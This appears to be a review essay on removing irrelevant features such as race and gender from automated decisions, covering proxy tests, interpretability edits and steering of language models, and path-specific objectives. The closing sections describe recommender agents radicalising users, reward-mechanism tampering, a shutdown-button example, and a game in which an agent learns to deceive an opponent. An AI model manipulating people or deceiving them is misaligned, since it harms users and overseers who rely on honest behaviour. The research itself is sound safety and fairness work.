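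They also propose a test of the model's errors, called conditional estimation parity. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average difference between the predicted and true risk should be the same for every group. Suppose applicants with the same income and debts have a true default risk of 10% in both groups, but a model predicts 10% for group A and 13% for group B. The model fails the test, but it would pass if group B's true risk were 13%.

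Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that nobody can observe the true process, but they use a 2018 Finnish credit case to show how courts can still reason about it. The tribunal rejected the use of place of residence because the lender had no evidence that residence indicated an individual's ability to repay. This suggests a practical rule that a company must justify each feature it uses.

The same case shows a weakness in the definition. Sargeant and Magnusson reason that gender should not be part of the true process because the law prohibits its use. But a legal ban can't change whether gender is related to repayment. It is clearer to say that gender may be predictively or even causally relevant to repayment but normatively irrelevant.

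### Applying the tests to neural networks

The Input Accountability Test works best when each input means something by itself, as height does. A language model that screens résumés receives fragments of words, and the correlation between one fragment and sex would reveal little. An employer could instead treat the model's final score as the input and test it against job performance. This would work for any model, but it could not show which feature caused a failure.

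Proxy use carries over to neural networks more naturally, because every unit performs a step. But a network can spread a feature over many units, each with only a weak association or little influence. The search used in 2017 tests single expressions, so it can miss such a proxy. Testing every combination of units is impossible, since a layer of 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ combinations. Datta and colleagues left deep learning to future work.

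In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) search for proxies spread across several inputs in models that add up weighted inputs. They let a proxy contain any fraction of each input's contribution, so the possible proxies form a continuous range that standard optimisation methods can search quickly. They measure association by the proxy's squared correlation with the protected attribute, and influence by the proxy's variance relative to that of the whole prediction. On two predictive policing datasets, the search was fast and accurately identified the parts of the models most problematic for disparate impact.

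Yeom and colleagues also let a reviewer exempt an input that is a business necessity, so that the search ignores proxies based on it. Their fast method can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the thresholds. The final layer of many neural networks is also a weighted sum, so the same search could in principle run there, with the network's internal units as the inputs. But it would miss a proxy that earlier layers had combined with other information.

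Another line of work defines proxies by causation instead of correlation. Under the definition in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), a model avoids proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value would not change the distribution of its predictions. To apply this definition, researchers need a causal diagram that includes how the proxy affects the other inputs. They might be able to draw one for a few loan variables, but it would be much harder for the text of a résumé.

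All these methods also require data on who belongs to which group, which companies often have to estimate. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that using estimated race in audits shrinks measured gaps even when the estimates are mostly accurate, and can create gaps that don't exist. A company that estimated race from names and addresses could therefore pass or fail the residual test because of errors in its group labels.

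Even if a search of a neural network found a proxy, the reviewer would see a pattern of numbers instead of a readable question about postcodes or study time. Datta and colleagues expected that complex models would need separate methods to explain what such a pattern represents, and researchers now use such methods on the internal features of language models.

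## Finding and removing irrelevant features inside language models

A reviewer can't judge whether a language model's features are relevant until someone has turned its internal numbers into something readable. The model processes text through a series of layers, each with a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list. To find a direction for race, a researcher can average the activations for applications with Black-associated names, do the same for white-associated names, and subtract one average from the other.

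Activation steering tests whether shifting a model's activations along a direction changes its output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running.

Unlike steering, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need the researcher to choose a concept first. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* that researchers hope this sparse description will split the activations into concepts that people recognise. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature of the model, and a person can read the texts that activate it most strongly and give it a label such as "words about women".

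### Deleting gender from a classifier of professions

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that uses sparse autoencoders to let a person delete irrelevant features from a classifier. The paper's classifier used a small language model, Pythia-70M, to label the subjects of short biographies as professors or nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly.

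The researchers first used software to find the 67 features that most affected the classifier's accuracy. They then looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in women's biographies. They set these 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

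| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was mostly sorting people by gender. After the deletions, its answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance. The researchers retrained it on the same data, in which gender still predicted every answer, so it could have gone back to relying on gender. It didn't, which suggests that the deletions had removed most of the gender information the classifier could easily use.

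Most methods for removing an accidental correlation need examples where it breaks down, such as biographies of male nurses. SHIFT needs only a person's judgement that a feature is irrelevant, so it can remove a feature even if the correlation always holds. This makes it unusually close to a relevance constraint. Marks and colleagues also tried using gender labels to pick the 55 features that mattered most for predicting gender. Deleting those features gave the same accuracy on profession as deleting the ones judged irrelevant, but lower accuracy for the worst-performing group. They couldn't apply SHIFT to the model's individual units because almost none had a meaning that a person could recognise.

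Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two larger models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on profession | Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 96.0% |
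| Simple classifier using a few autoencoder features | 90.5% | 95.0% |

Deleting features brought the gender measure close to chance in both models, but accuracy on profession barely improved until the researchers retrained the classifier. The original classifier had probably given too little weight to the relevant features because it could rely on gender. The simple classifier in the last row did almost as well as SHIFT on the larger model. Yin and colleagues found the important features much faster, in 107 seconds instead of 908 for the larger model. These times exclude the time a person spent reading and judging dozens of features for each model.

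*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automated benchmark, in which a language model or a statistical probe chooses the features to delete. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves. For the original SHIFT experiment without retraining, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Automation makes autoencoders easier to compare, but it removes the human judgement about relevance that made SHIFT useful for enforcing a rule.

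### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

SHIFT works on a classifier trained for one task, but employers may instead use a general language model and describe the task in a prompt. Karvonen and Marks found racial and gender gaps in such models. They tried to remove the gaps by editing the activations of four open models, since outsiders can't edit those of commercial models.

They found directions for race and gender by comparing average activations on short artificial scenarios from an earlier discrimination study. For each direction, they calculated the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to that midpoint:

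edited activation = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, *v*·*u* is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose positions average 3 for Black-associated names and 1 for white-associated names, so the midpoint is 2. If one applicant's activation is at 3.4 and another's is at 0.8, both move to 2, and the activations passed to later layers no longer differ along this direction. The edit does not change the activation in any perpendicular direction. Karvonen and Marks applied it to every word fragment in every layer, for both race and gender.

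The edit reduced Mistral Small 24B's 11-point racial gap in interview rates to nearly zero. Across all the models and prompts tested, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. In settings where the models had shown little bias, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit didn't reduce the gaps by disrupting decisions in general.

Karvonen and Marks measured the cost in ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

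| Model | Points lost through the edit | Score without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% |

A cruder edit that set the position along each direction to zero, rather than to the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any position the models normally produce, while the midpoint lies between two typical ones. An employer could use the edit only for hiring decisions, so the losses on MMLU need not affect the model's other work.

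Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked well on real résumés, including those where the only hint of race was the applicant's college. They report that an earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed about half the racial bias from two smaller models but generalised poorly to prompts with different templates. The two studies used different methods and different models, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

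This kind of edit removes only the concepts someone has chosen. Karvonen and Marks treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female, and they did not look for age or disability. An edited model could still respond to other irrelevant details, such as an applicant's font. SHIFT has an advantage because the reviewer sees whatever influential features the software finds, including ones nobody suspected.

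### Equal approvals and a hidden race signal

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined the internals of a model whose decisions showed no visible inequality, unlike those of the models Karvonen and Marks edited. The paper is a preliminary draft from May 2026 by two Bank of England researchers and doesn't represent the Bank's views.

The experiment used 1,500 pairs of made-up mortgage applications. Each application gave a name, an income, a credit score range, the loan amount, its size relative to the property's value, and a county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 Black-associated names or 15 white-associated ones. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 48 layers, had to answer A for approval or B for denial.

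The model approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, as a lender would want. It approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decision differed in 22 pairs, favoring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10, which is about what chance would produce. The model's confidence, measured by the difference between its scores for A and B, didn't differ significantly by race either.

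Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the end of each prompt, where the model makes its decision. They subtracted the activations for the white-associated name from those for the Black-associated name and averaged the result over all 1,500 pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They take this to mean that the model amplifies information about race and removes it just before answering.

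At both layer 24 and layer 46, the difference was about 1% of the typical activation, so most of its growth between those layers seems to reflect a general increase in the size of the model's activations. The fall at the end could have a similar explanation, because models of this type rescale their activations after the last layer.

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether the difference could affect decisions by using it to steer the model. For 100 pairs of applications, they added the average difference, multiplied by up to 40, at various layers. Before steering, the model approved 32 of the 100 applications with white-associated names. Steering these towards the Black-associated average in layers 18 to 24 reversed almost all the approvals at the highest strength. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

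| Applications steered | Original decision | Steered towards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated names | Approved | Black-associated average | Almost all reversed |
| Black-associated names | Denied | White-associated average | Far fewer reversed |
| White-associated names | Denied | Black-associated average | No notable effect |
| Black-associated names | Approved | White-associated average | Apparently no notable effect |

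The last row matters, although the paper's wording about it is unclear. Steering may have reversed so few denials because many of the denied applicants probably had poor credit and would be hard to approve whatever their names. But poor credit could not explain why steering reversed approvals in one direction and apparently not in the other. Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a hidden bias that comparing outputs would not reveal.

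The asymmetry took a different form in Qwen 2.5 14B. This model also approved both groups at similar rates and had a growing difference between them, but steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names. If the asymmetry came from a stereotype common in training text, one would expect the two models to agree. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, also approved the groups equally, but steering often made it stop favouring either of the two permitted answers, so its results could not be interpreted.

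The late layers of Gemma 3 had the largest race difference, yet steering there had no effect. To test whether the late difference was just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took it from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24, where steering worked. The difference from layer 46 reversed every approval at a multiplier of only 10, so it contained something that could affect decisions. But it was much longer than layer 24's own difference, which may be why a smaller multiplier was enough.

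As a placebo test, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer approvals, so the original result probably didn't come only from swapping one name for another. They don't mention scaling the placebo differences to the same length as the racial one, so part of the contrast could again be due to size. Steering with random directions of equal length would have been a useful test.

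They also searched for race with sparse autoencoders that Google had released for the model. They looked at four layers for features whose activity differed by race after accounting for income, credit score and the other details. None of these features was recognisably connected to race. The information may be spread across many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too small to include it. A reviewer using SHIFT on this model would probably have found no race feature to delete.

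Tripathy and Buckmann also found that someone acting in bad faith could make the model discriminate.

### Representing a feature and using it

A model represents a feature if someone can read the feature from its activations. It uses the feature if changing the feature in ordinary operation would change the model's decisions. The mortgage study gives good evidence that Gemma 3 represents race, or something closely tied to racially associated names. Representing a feature doesn't by itself break a rule about what a decision may be based on, just as a loan officer can notice an applicant's race without relying on it.

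The steering results suggest that the model uses the feature, but they don't prove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain why with a thought experiment. They imagine a language model that correctly matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects, with an added unit that records whether the subject is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A researcher could still define a direction that combines this unit with the part of the model that controls verbs. Moving activations along that direction would change the verb, so the model would appear to use gender to choose the verb.

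Sutter and colleagues found similar cases in real models. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They located a small part of its activations that seemed to control whether it carried a one, since changing that part changed the answer by ten. When they deleted the part, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, close to the result of deleting random parts of the same size, so the model could evidently add without it. They caution that the test isn't conclusive, because models sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

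This problem is less likely to affect the mortgage study, because Tripathy and Buckmann used a plain average difference. Sutter and colleagues searched for a direction that would produce the desired change in the output, which makes an accidental connection much easier to find. But a plain difference can still overlap slightly with whatever the model uses to approve or deny loans, and a large multiplier would make that overlap affect the model's decisions.

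Suppose a model approves applications that score above zero, and changing the race that a name suggests shifts the model's activations in a direction that lowers the score by 0.05. An application that scores 1.8 is approved under either name. If a researcher makes the shift 40 times larger, the score falls by 2 and the model denies the application. This shows that the direction can affect the decision, but the effect of a real name is only a fortieth as large and would change the outcome only for applications that score within 0.05 of zero.

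The study's output test limits how large the racial effect could be without steering. Decisions differed in 22 of 1,500 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of white-associated names runs from about −0.5 to 0.75 percentage points. A small racial effect is still possible, but not one close in size to the reversals that steering produced.

Those 22 pairs are also the study's clearest evidence that an irrelevant feature affected decisions. The researchers read each decision directly from the model's scores, without random sampling, so only the name could have changed the outcome, apart from possible rounding errors. The effects nearly cancelled out by race, so the model would pass a fairness audit. It would still break a rule against using irrelevant features, because a name has no bearing on anyone's ability to repay a mortgage.

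### When steering creates an unnatural state

If a difference is about 1% of the activation's size, adding 40 times that difference changes the activation by roughly 40%. The model may never reach such a state when reading a real application. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how these states can mislead researchers even without a large multiplier.

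One example is a tiny network that sorts lists of four numbers into classes A and B. One of its units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and switches on if the result is positive. It never switches on for a natural member of either class. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| List of numbers | Result for the unit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Natural member of A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | Off |
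| Natural member of B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | Off |
| The same member of B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | On |

Steering switches on only this unit, which the network never uses to recognise real members of A. The network then classifies the member of B as A, which wrongly suggests that the difference captures how it tells the classes apart.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models, including average differences and sparse autoencoders, and found that all three moved activations outside their natural range. They stress that this can be harmless, for example when later layers don't use the part that changed. Whether it matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In the mortgage study, unnatural activations are a bigger problem if the goal is to show how Gemma 3 handles ordinary applications than if it is to show that a race signal could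 affect the model under some conditions.

Tripathy and Buckmann respond to the worry about noise mainly by pointing out that the placebo differences had much less effect and that differences from late layers worked in the middle of the model. They also note that the racial difference is small relative to the activations, whose values have almost the same distribution for both groups. This is true before steering, but it doesn't show that the activations remain normal after the difference has been multiplied by 40. They detected the breakdown in Llama by tracking whether the models still favoured the two permitted answers. That check can detect a model that has become incoherent, but not one that produces normal answers through unusual internal processing.

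A more direct check would compare steered activations with natural ones. In a study of how Gemma 3 states its confidence, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the disturbance caused by steering with the normal variation among activations from 3,000 trials. Steering at a neighbouring position disturbed the activations about as much but had a very different effect on the stated confidence, so general disruption was a poor explanation for the result. Another option is to replace straight-line steering with the method in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which keeps activations on the curved surface where natural ones lie. Repeating the mortgage experiment this way would show whether the reversals depend on leaving that surface.

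The earlier tests for proxy use in simpler models avoided much of this problem by swapping in values from other real applicants. The closest equivalent here would be a multiplier of about 1. The paired applications already come close to that test, because changing the name changes the race signal by a natural amount. On that evidence, Gemma 3's use of race in these decisions was too small to detect.

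### Removing a signal to test whether it matters

Researchers use steering to test whether a signal is enough to change a decision, and remove the signal to test whether the model was relying on it. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race direction in their hiring models, the racial gaps nearly disappeared, so those models were using race or something very close to it. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report a comparable removal. If they neutralised the difference and the same 22 pairs still received different decisions, something else about the names would probably be responsible.

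The distinction also matters in hiring, where *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a pattern similar to the mortgage results. It identified a direction that represents a person's expertise, and steering along it noticeably changed hiring decisions. The models' internal expertise scores differed by race and gender, but their hiring rates didn't differ significantly. The concern here is that a feature relevant to hiring may also contain information about race. Deleting the expertise feature would therefore remove information the employer needs.

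Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Gemma 3 learned to suppress its race signal during post-training, but they acknowledge that they haven't established the role of this training. Comparing Gemma 3 with its untuned version doesn't help much, because the untuned version approved every application regardless of credit risk, so it had no racial gap in approvals for post-training to remove.

Post-training can even increase the influence of race in hiring decisions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for Black and female candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. In Olmo 3 32B, race's contribution to the hiring decision rose mainly in the deeper layers. The models also became three to five times as responsive to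 qualifications, so some of the change occurred because they had begun to distinguish between candidates at all. Bone and colleagues had found a smaller and less consistent shift, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the models and the test.

### What an internal audit can establish

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require vendors to test both the outputs and the internals of their models. A vendor would inject directions for race, gender and age at the layers that matter most for decisions, and show that the outcomes don't change systematically. This could reveal weaknesses that an output test misses. Such weaknesses are worth looking for because, in the hiring experiments, models that treated groups almost equally under simple prompts did not always do so under realistic ones. The mortgage prompts were also simple, with no company description and no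 limit on approvals.

But the result would depend on how much the vendor amplified each direction. With a large enough multiplier, even a slight overlap between race and the decision could reverse an approval, so a model that hardly uses race might fail the test. A regulator could limit the test to the range found in real applications and ask the vendor to remove each direction as well as amplify it. The tests would also need to use the lender's actual prompts.

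A stricter rule could forbid a lending model from representing race at all. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether that would be desirable, because demographic information may help a model with other tasks. A general model also has to understand names and pronouns to answer ordinary questions. Neutralising race only while the model makes lending decisions would interfere less with its other uses, although Gemma 3 12B's 3.7-point drop on MMLU suggests that the decisions might get worse.

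No current method can show that every irrelevant feature is gone. The sparse autoencoders used for SHIFT left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained, and a feature could be hidden in that part. Marks and colleagues measured the unexplained part's influence on the model and could see that it mattered, but a reviewer can't read it and decide whether it is relevant. The mortgage study shows that an autoencoder search can also miss a signal that simple averaging detects.

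Testing an edit on more examples makes it less likely that harmful effects go unnoticed, but can't rule them out, because checking every possible context isn't feasible. Grant and colleagues show that an edit can look harmless in one context and change the model's behaviour in another. A model that passes with one set of mortgage forms could behave differently when a bank adds a paragraph about its ideal customer.

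An audit can support narrower claims, such as that neutralising one direction representing race in the model's activations changed fewer than 1% of decisions on a bank's own applications. To test this, the auditor needs to edit the activations while the model runs, but New York's auditors typically don't have direct access to the vendor's software. Huang and colleagues speculate about a tool that would let a hiring manager check whether a résumé screener relies on names or locations, and then edit it.

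## Objectives that ignore chosen causal channels

An agent can use only acceptable features and still pursue its goal by unacceptable means. For example, a recommender system that considers only a reader's interests might earn more clicks by making the reader's opinions more extreme, if that makes the reader easier to predict. One remedy is to restrict what the agent can access. Another is to change its objective so that it gains nothing by acting through the unwanted causal channel, even though it still could.

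### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to study both what an agent responds to and what it acts through. A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent maximises), and the rest describe the world. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the agent observes that node's value before deciding.

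In one example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school influences the student's education and therefore the grade. Gender has no effect on grades. The model observes the applicant's high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

A variable has a response incentive if, under every best policy, changing the variable would change the decision in some situation. To find out whether this is possible, an analyst first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that can't improve it, given everything else the agent observes. In this example, that removes the arrow from gender but not the one from high school. The analyst then looks for a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. A chain still runs from race through high school to the prediction, so the model can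 have a response incentive on race without observing it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every best policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it. A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing the person's attribute would have changed the decision. Unlike the matched-résumé tests, this comparison lets other features change with the attribute. For example, changing an applicant's race may also change the school they attended, and therefore the prediction.

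If there is a response incentive on race, better training won't make the model fair, because the most accurate predictors are all unfair. The university has to change the task, for example by withholding the student's high school from the model, which breaks the causal chain from race to the prediction. In this small example, that leaves the model with only gender, which predicts nothing. Even without a response incentive, a badly trained model could still be unfair by reacting to gender by accident.

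The same reasoning applies to the lender that deleted the group label but kept the postcode. If group membership influences where people live, it still affects the prediction through the postcode. But the definition counts only causal effects. If group and postcode merely shared a cause, such as where a person's grandparents settled, changing the group would not change the postcode, and the model would count as fair.

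An instrumental control incentive concerns an agent's effects rather than its inputs. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can gain by steering that variable. The formal test is whether expected utility would change if the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. In a diagram, the agent can have this incentive only if a chain runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. For a recommender that maximises clicks, one such chain runs from posts to the reader's opinions to clicks.

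A limit on features therefore breaks the chains of arrows that lead from a forbidden variable into the decision, while a limit on means breaks those that lead from the decision through a forbidden variable to the utility.

An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), considered more broadly whether an agent would gain from being given control of a variable. In a fitness-tracking example, control over the tracker's firmware is valuable for the information it provides, and control over physical activity is valuable for its direct effect. The later definition excludes variables that the agent can't influence, such as the opinions a reader held before seeing any posts.

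Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chain in a diagram shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and that the analyst must already know the causal relationships. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it identifies the incentives in a given system but doesn't install new ones. Removing an incentive requires changing the system. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate, fixed model of the reader's original preferences. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the reader's opinions, provided the model's predictions don't already include the effect of earlier posts.

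### Maximising a quantity while ignoring a channel

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor formalised a more general version of this remedy, based on an idea from Chris Olah. Let *A* be the agent's action, *B* the channel it should ignore, and *C* the outcome, which has utility *U*(*C*). To judge a new policy *d′* against the agent's current policy *d*, the calculation uses two separate actions:

1. Draw an action *A* from *d*, and let it determine *B*.
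2. Draw another action *A′* from *d′*, and let *A′* and that value of *B* determine *C*.
3. Average *U*(*C*) over many such draws.

A policy *d* is optimal if no other policy *d′* has a higher average score. The agent can't improve its score by changing *B*, because *B* always comes from the current policy.

An agent that ignores a causal channel can be badly wrong about what will happen. Suppose an agent picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and copies it, and the agent earns 1 point if the two numbers differ. The agent always earns nothing. If its objective ignores effects that pass through the opponent's choice, always picking 0 isn't optimal, because the calculation fixes the opponent's choice at 0 and picking 1 would then score a point. Always picking 1 fails for the same reason. The only optimal policy is to pick each number half the time, which scores 0.5 in the calculation, though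 the agent still earns nothing.

A more serious objection is that the agent also ignores useful evidence about what will happen in the channel. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 points if the person presses the button, a staple is worth 2 if they don't, and any other outcome is worth nothing.

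| Policy | Score when ignoring the button channel | Points actually earned, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always make a staple | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The sensible policy is to follow the coin, but an agent using Taylor's rule would make paperclips every time. The rule draws the button press from a separate run of events in which the coin may have landed the other way, so the agent can't use the coin it saw to predict the button.

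The purpose of making the agent ignore the button was to stop it from influencing the button. This agent had no influence over the button anyway, so that purpose gives it no reason to ignore the coin, even though the coin matters only through the button. With a shutdown button, ignoring such information could be dangerous, because an agent that saw people preparing to switch it off would have no reason to bring its work to a safe stop first.

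### Delicate state and the default action

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) developed the idea for agents that act over many steps. The paper calls part of an agent's environment delicate if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example, since a developer may have no acceptable ranking of beliefs to put into a reward. Another is the mechanism that calculates the agent's reward, because an agent that altered the mechanism could also remove the penalty for doing so.

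Their method needs a default action, which serves as a reference. If *a* is the action under consideration, *a₀* the default action and *Z* the delicate state, the two objectives are, in simplified notation:

ordinary score of *a* = expected *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))

path-specific score of *a* = expected *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a₀*))

*Z*(*a₀*) is what the delicate state would have been if the agent had taken the default action. Everything else follows from the action the agent is considering. The agent gets no credit for what it achieves by changing *Z*, because *Z*(*a₀*) is the same whichever action it considers.

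Suppose a news site can recommend article A or article B. Article A earns 5 clicks directly and 4 more by shifting the reader's opinions. Article B earns 7 clicks directly and does not change the reader's opinions. The default action is to recommend nothing, which does not change them either.

| | Clicks if opinions stay the same | Clicks if opinions have shifted | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
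|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Article B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The ordinary objective favours A, but the path-specific objective favours B because it doesn't count clicks earned through the reader's opinions. Choosing B gives the site two fewer clicks.

The result depends on the default action. If the default were to recommend A, the calculation would use shifted opinions for both articles, and A would win 9 to 7. A site that has always recommended A might regard that as its normal behaviour, so choosing the default is partly a judgement about which influence is acceptable.

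The agent can still respond to changes it didn't cause. If an election had already shifted the reader's opinions, the correct comparison would again be 9 to 7, and recommending A would no longer exploit a shift that the agent had produced. This also partly answers the objection about the coin. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to forecast the delicate state from the current situation, assuming that the agent follows a trustworthy default policy, and such a forecast could take the coin into account. A cruder option in the same paper, freezing the delicate state at its present value, would miss a button press that hasn't happened yet.

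### A blocked path and a simulated recommender

The paper illustrates the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. When the person's position is the delicate state, the agent takes the long path, because the points are calculated as if the person stayed where they are.

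Farquhar and colleagues also made the agent act at random 10% of the time. When it accidentally pushed the person in, it took the short path, which was now open. Its average reward rose to 1.43. If each push carried a penalty of 11 points, which the agent never saw, the average would be 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

Their larger experiment simulated a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks chose articles and learned to predict clicks. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Every ten steps, the software replaced the least successful networks with copies of the most successful ones. This favored networks whose users had developed predictable tastes.

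The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought it fair to earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decided which networks to copy. One version calculated the score with users' preferences frozen at their starting values, and another used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced.

The path-specific versions slowed preference drift over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions, with little loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An older method, which moved the networks between groups of users, seemed to work at first but eventually led to more drift.

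Preferences still drifted under every version. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations changed them faster, since an accurate network shows the same topics more often.

### What the method cannot remove

The drift happened because a path-specific objective removes the reward for changing the delicate state but doesn't protect the state itself. The method is safe only if the delicate state is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. But they also describe a case where this fails because the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. Suppose article B in the earlier example radicalised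 readers instead of leaving their opinions alone. Its path-specific score would still be 7, so the agent would recommend it despite having no incentive to radicalise anyone.

Stability is also hard to prove, because a single harmful accident is enough to show that a state is unstable, however many harmless ones came before it.

The designer also has to draw the causal graph and decide which variables count as delicate. These can be hard to separate from the rest, since a reader's opinions affect their interests, and both affect how often they visit. If the graph omits the path from article to mood to clicks, the agent can still gain by making readers angry. Even with the right graph, the designer needs some way to observe opinions, which is much harder than counting clicks.

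The biggest technical problem is estimating the score. The article example assumed that A's 9 clicks split into 5 and 4, but a real site would record only the 9. A randomised experiment could compare readers who saw A with readers who saw nothing, but this would measure only the total effect. For decisions with effects over more than one step, Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments generally can't separate the total effect into its parts.

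Suppose article A makes readers stay longer on the site. Longer visits bring more clicks directly, and they also expose readers to more material that shifts their opinions. The path-specific score combines the clicks from the long visit with the opinions the same reader would have had after a shorter, default visit. No reader is in both situations at once, but a designer can calculate the score in a simulator by running the same simulated reader through both visits with the same random events. Outside a simulator, the calculation needs further assumptions that experiments can't fully test.

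Blocking a channel can also block good uses of it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, a war game, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It earns 2 points if an opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak agent, but sees only whether the agent defends or retreats. An agent that always defends hides its weakness and averages 2.9 points, while an honest one averages 2.8. When the researchers removed the agent's influence on the opponent from its training, it learned the honest policy.

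In the second game, the agent knew a number that another player had to guess. It usually earned points when the guess was right, but one time in ten it could earn more from a particular wrong guess. Either way, it could affect its score only by influencing the other player, so it learned nothing when that influence was removed. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a shield, a program that checks whether a new policy is deceptive before the agent adopts it. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. However, the shield checked every possible situation, which would probably be impractical in larger settings.

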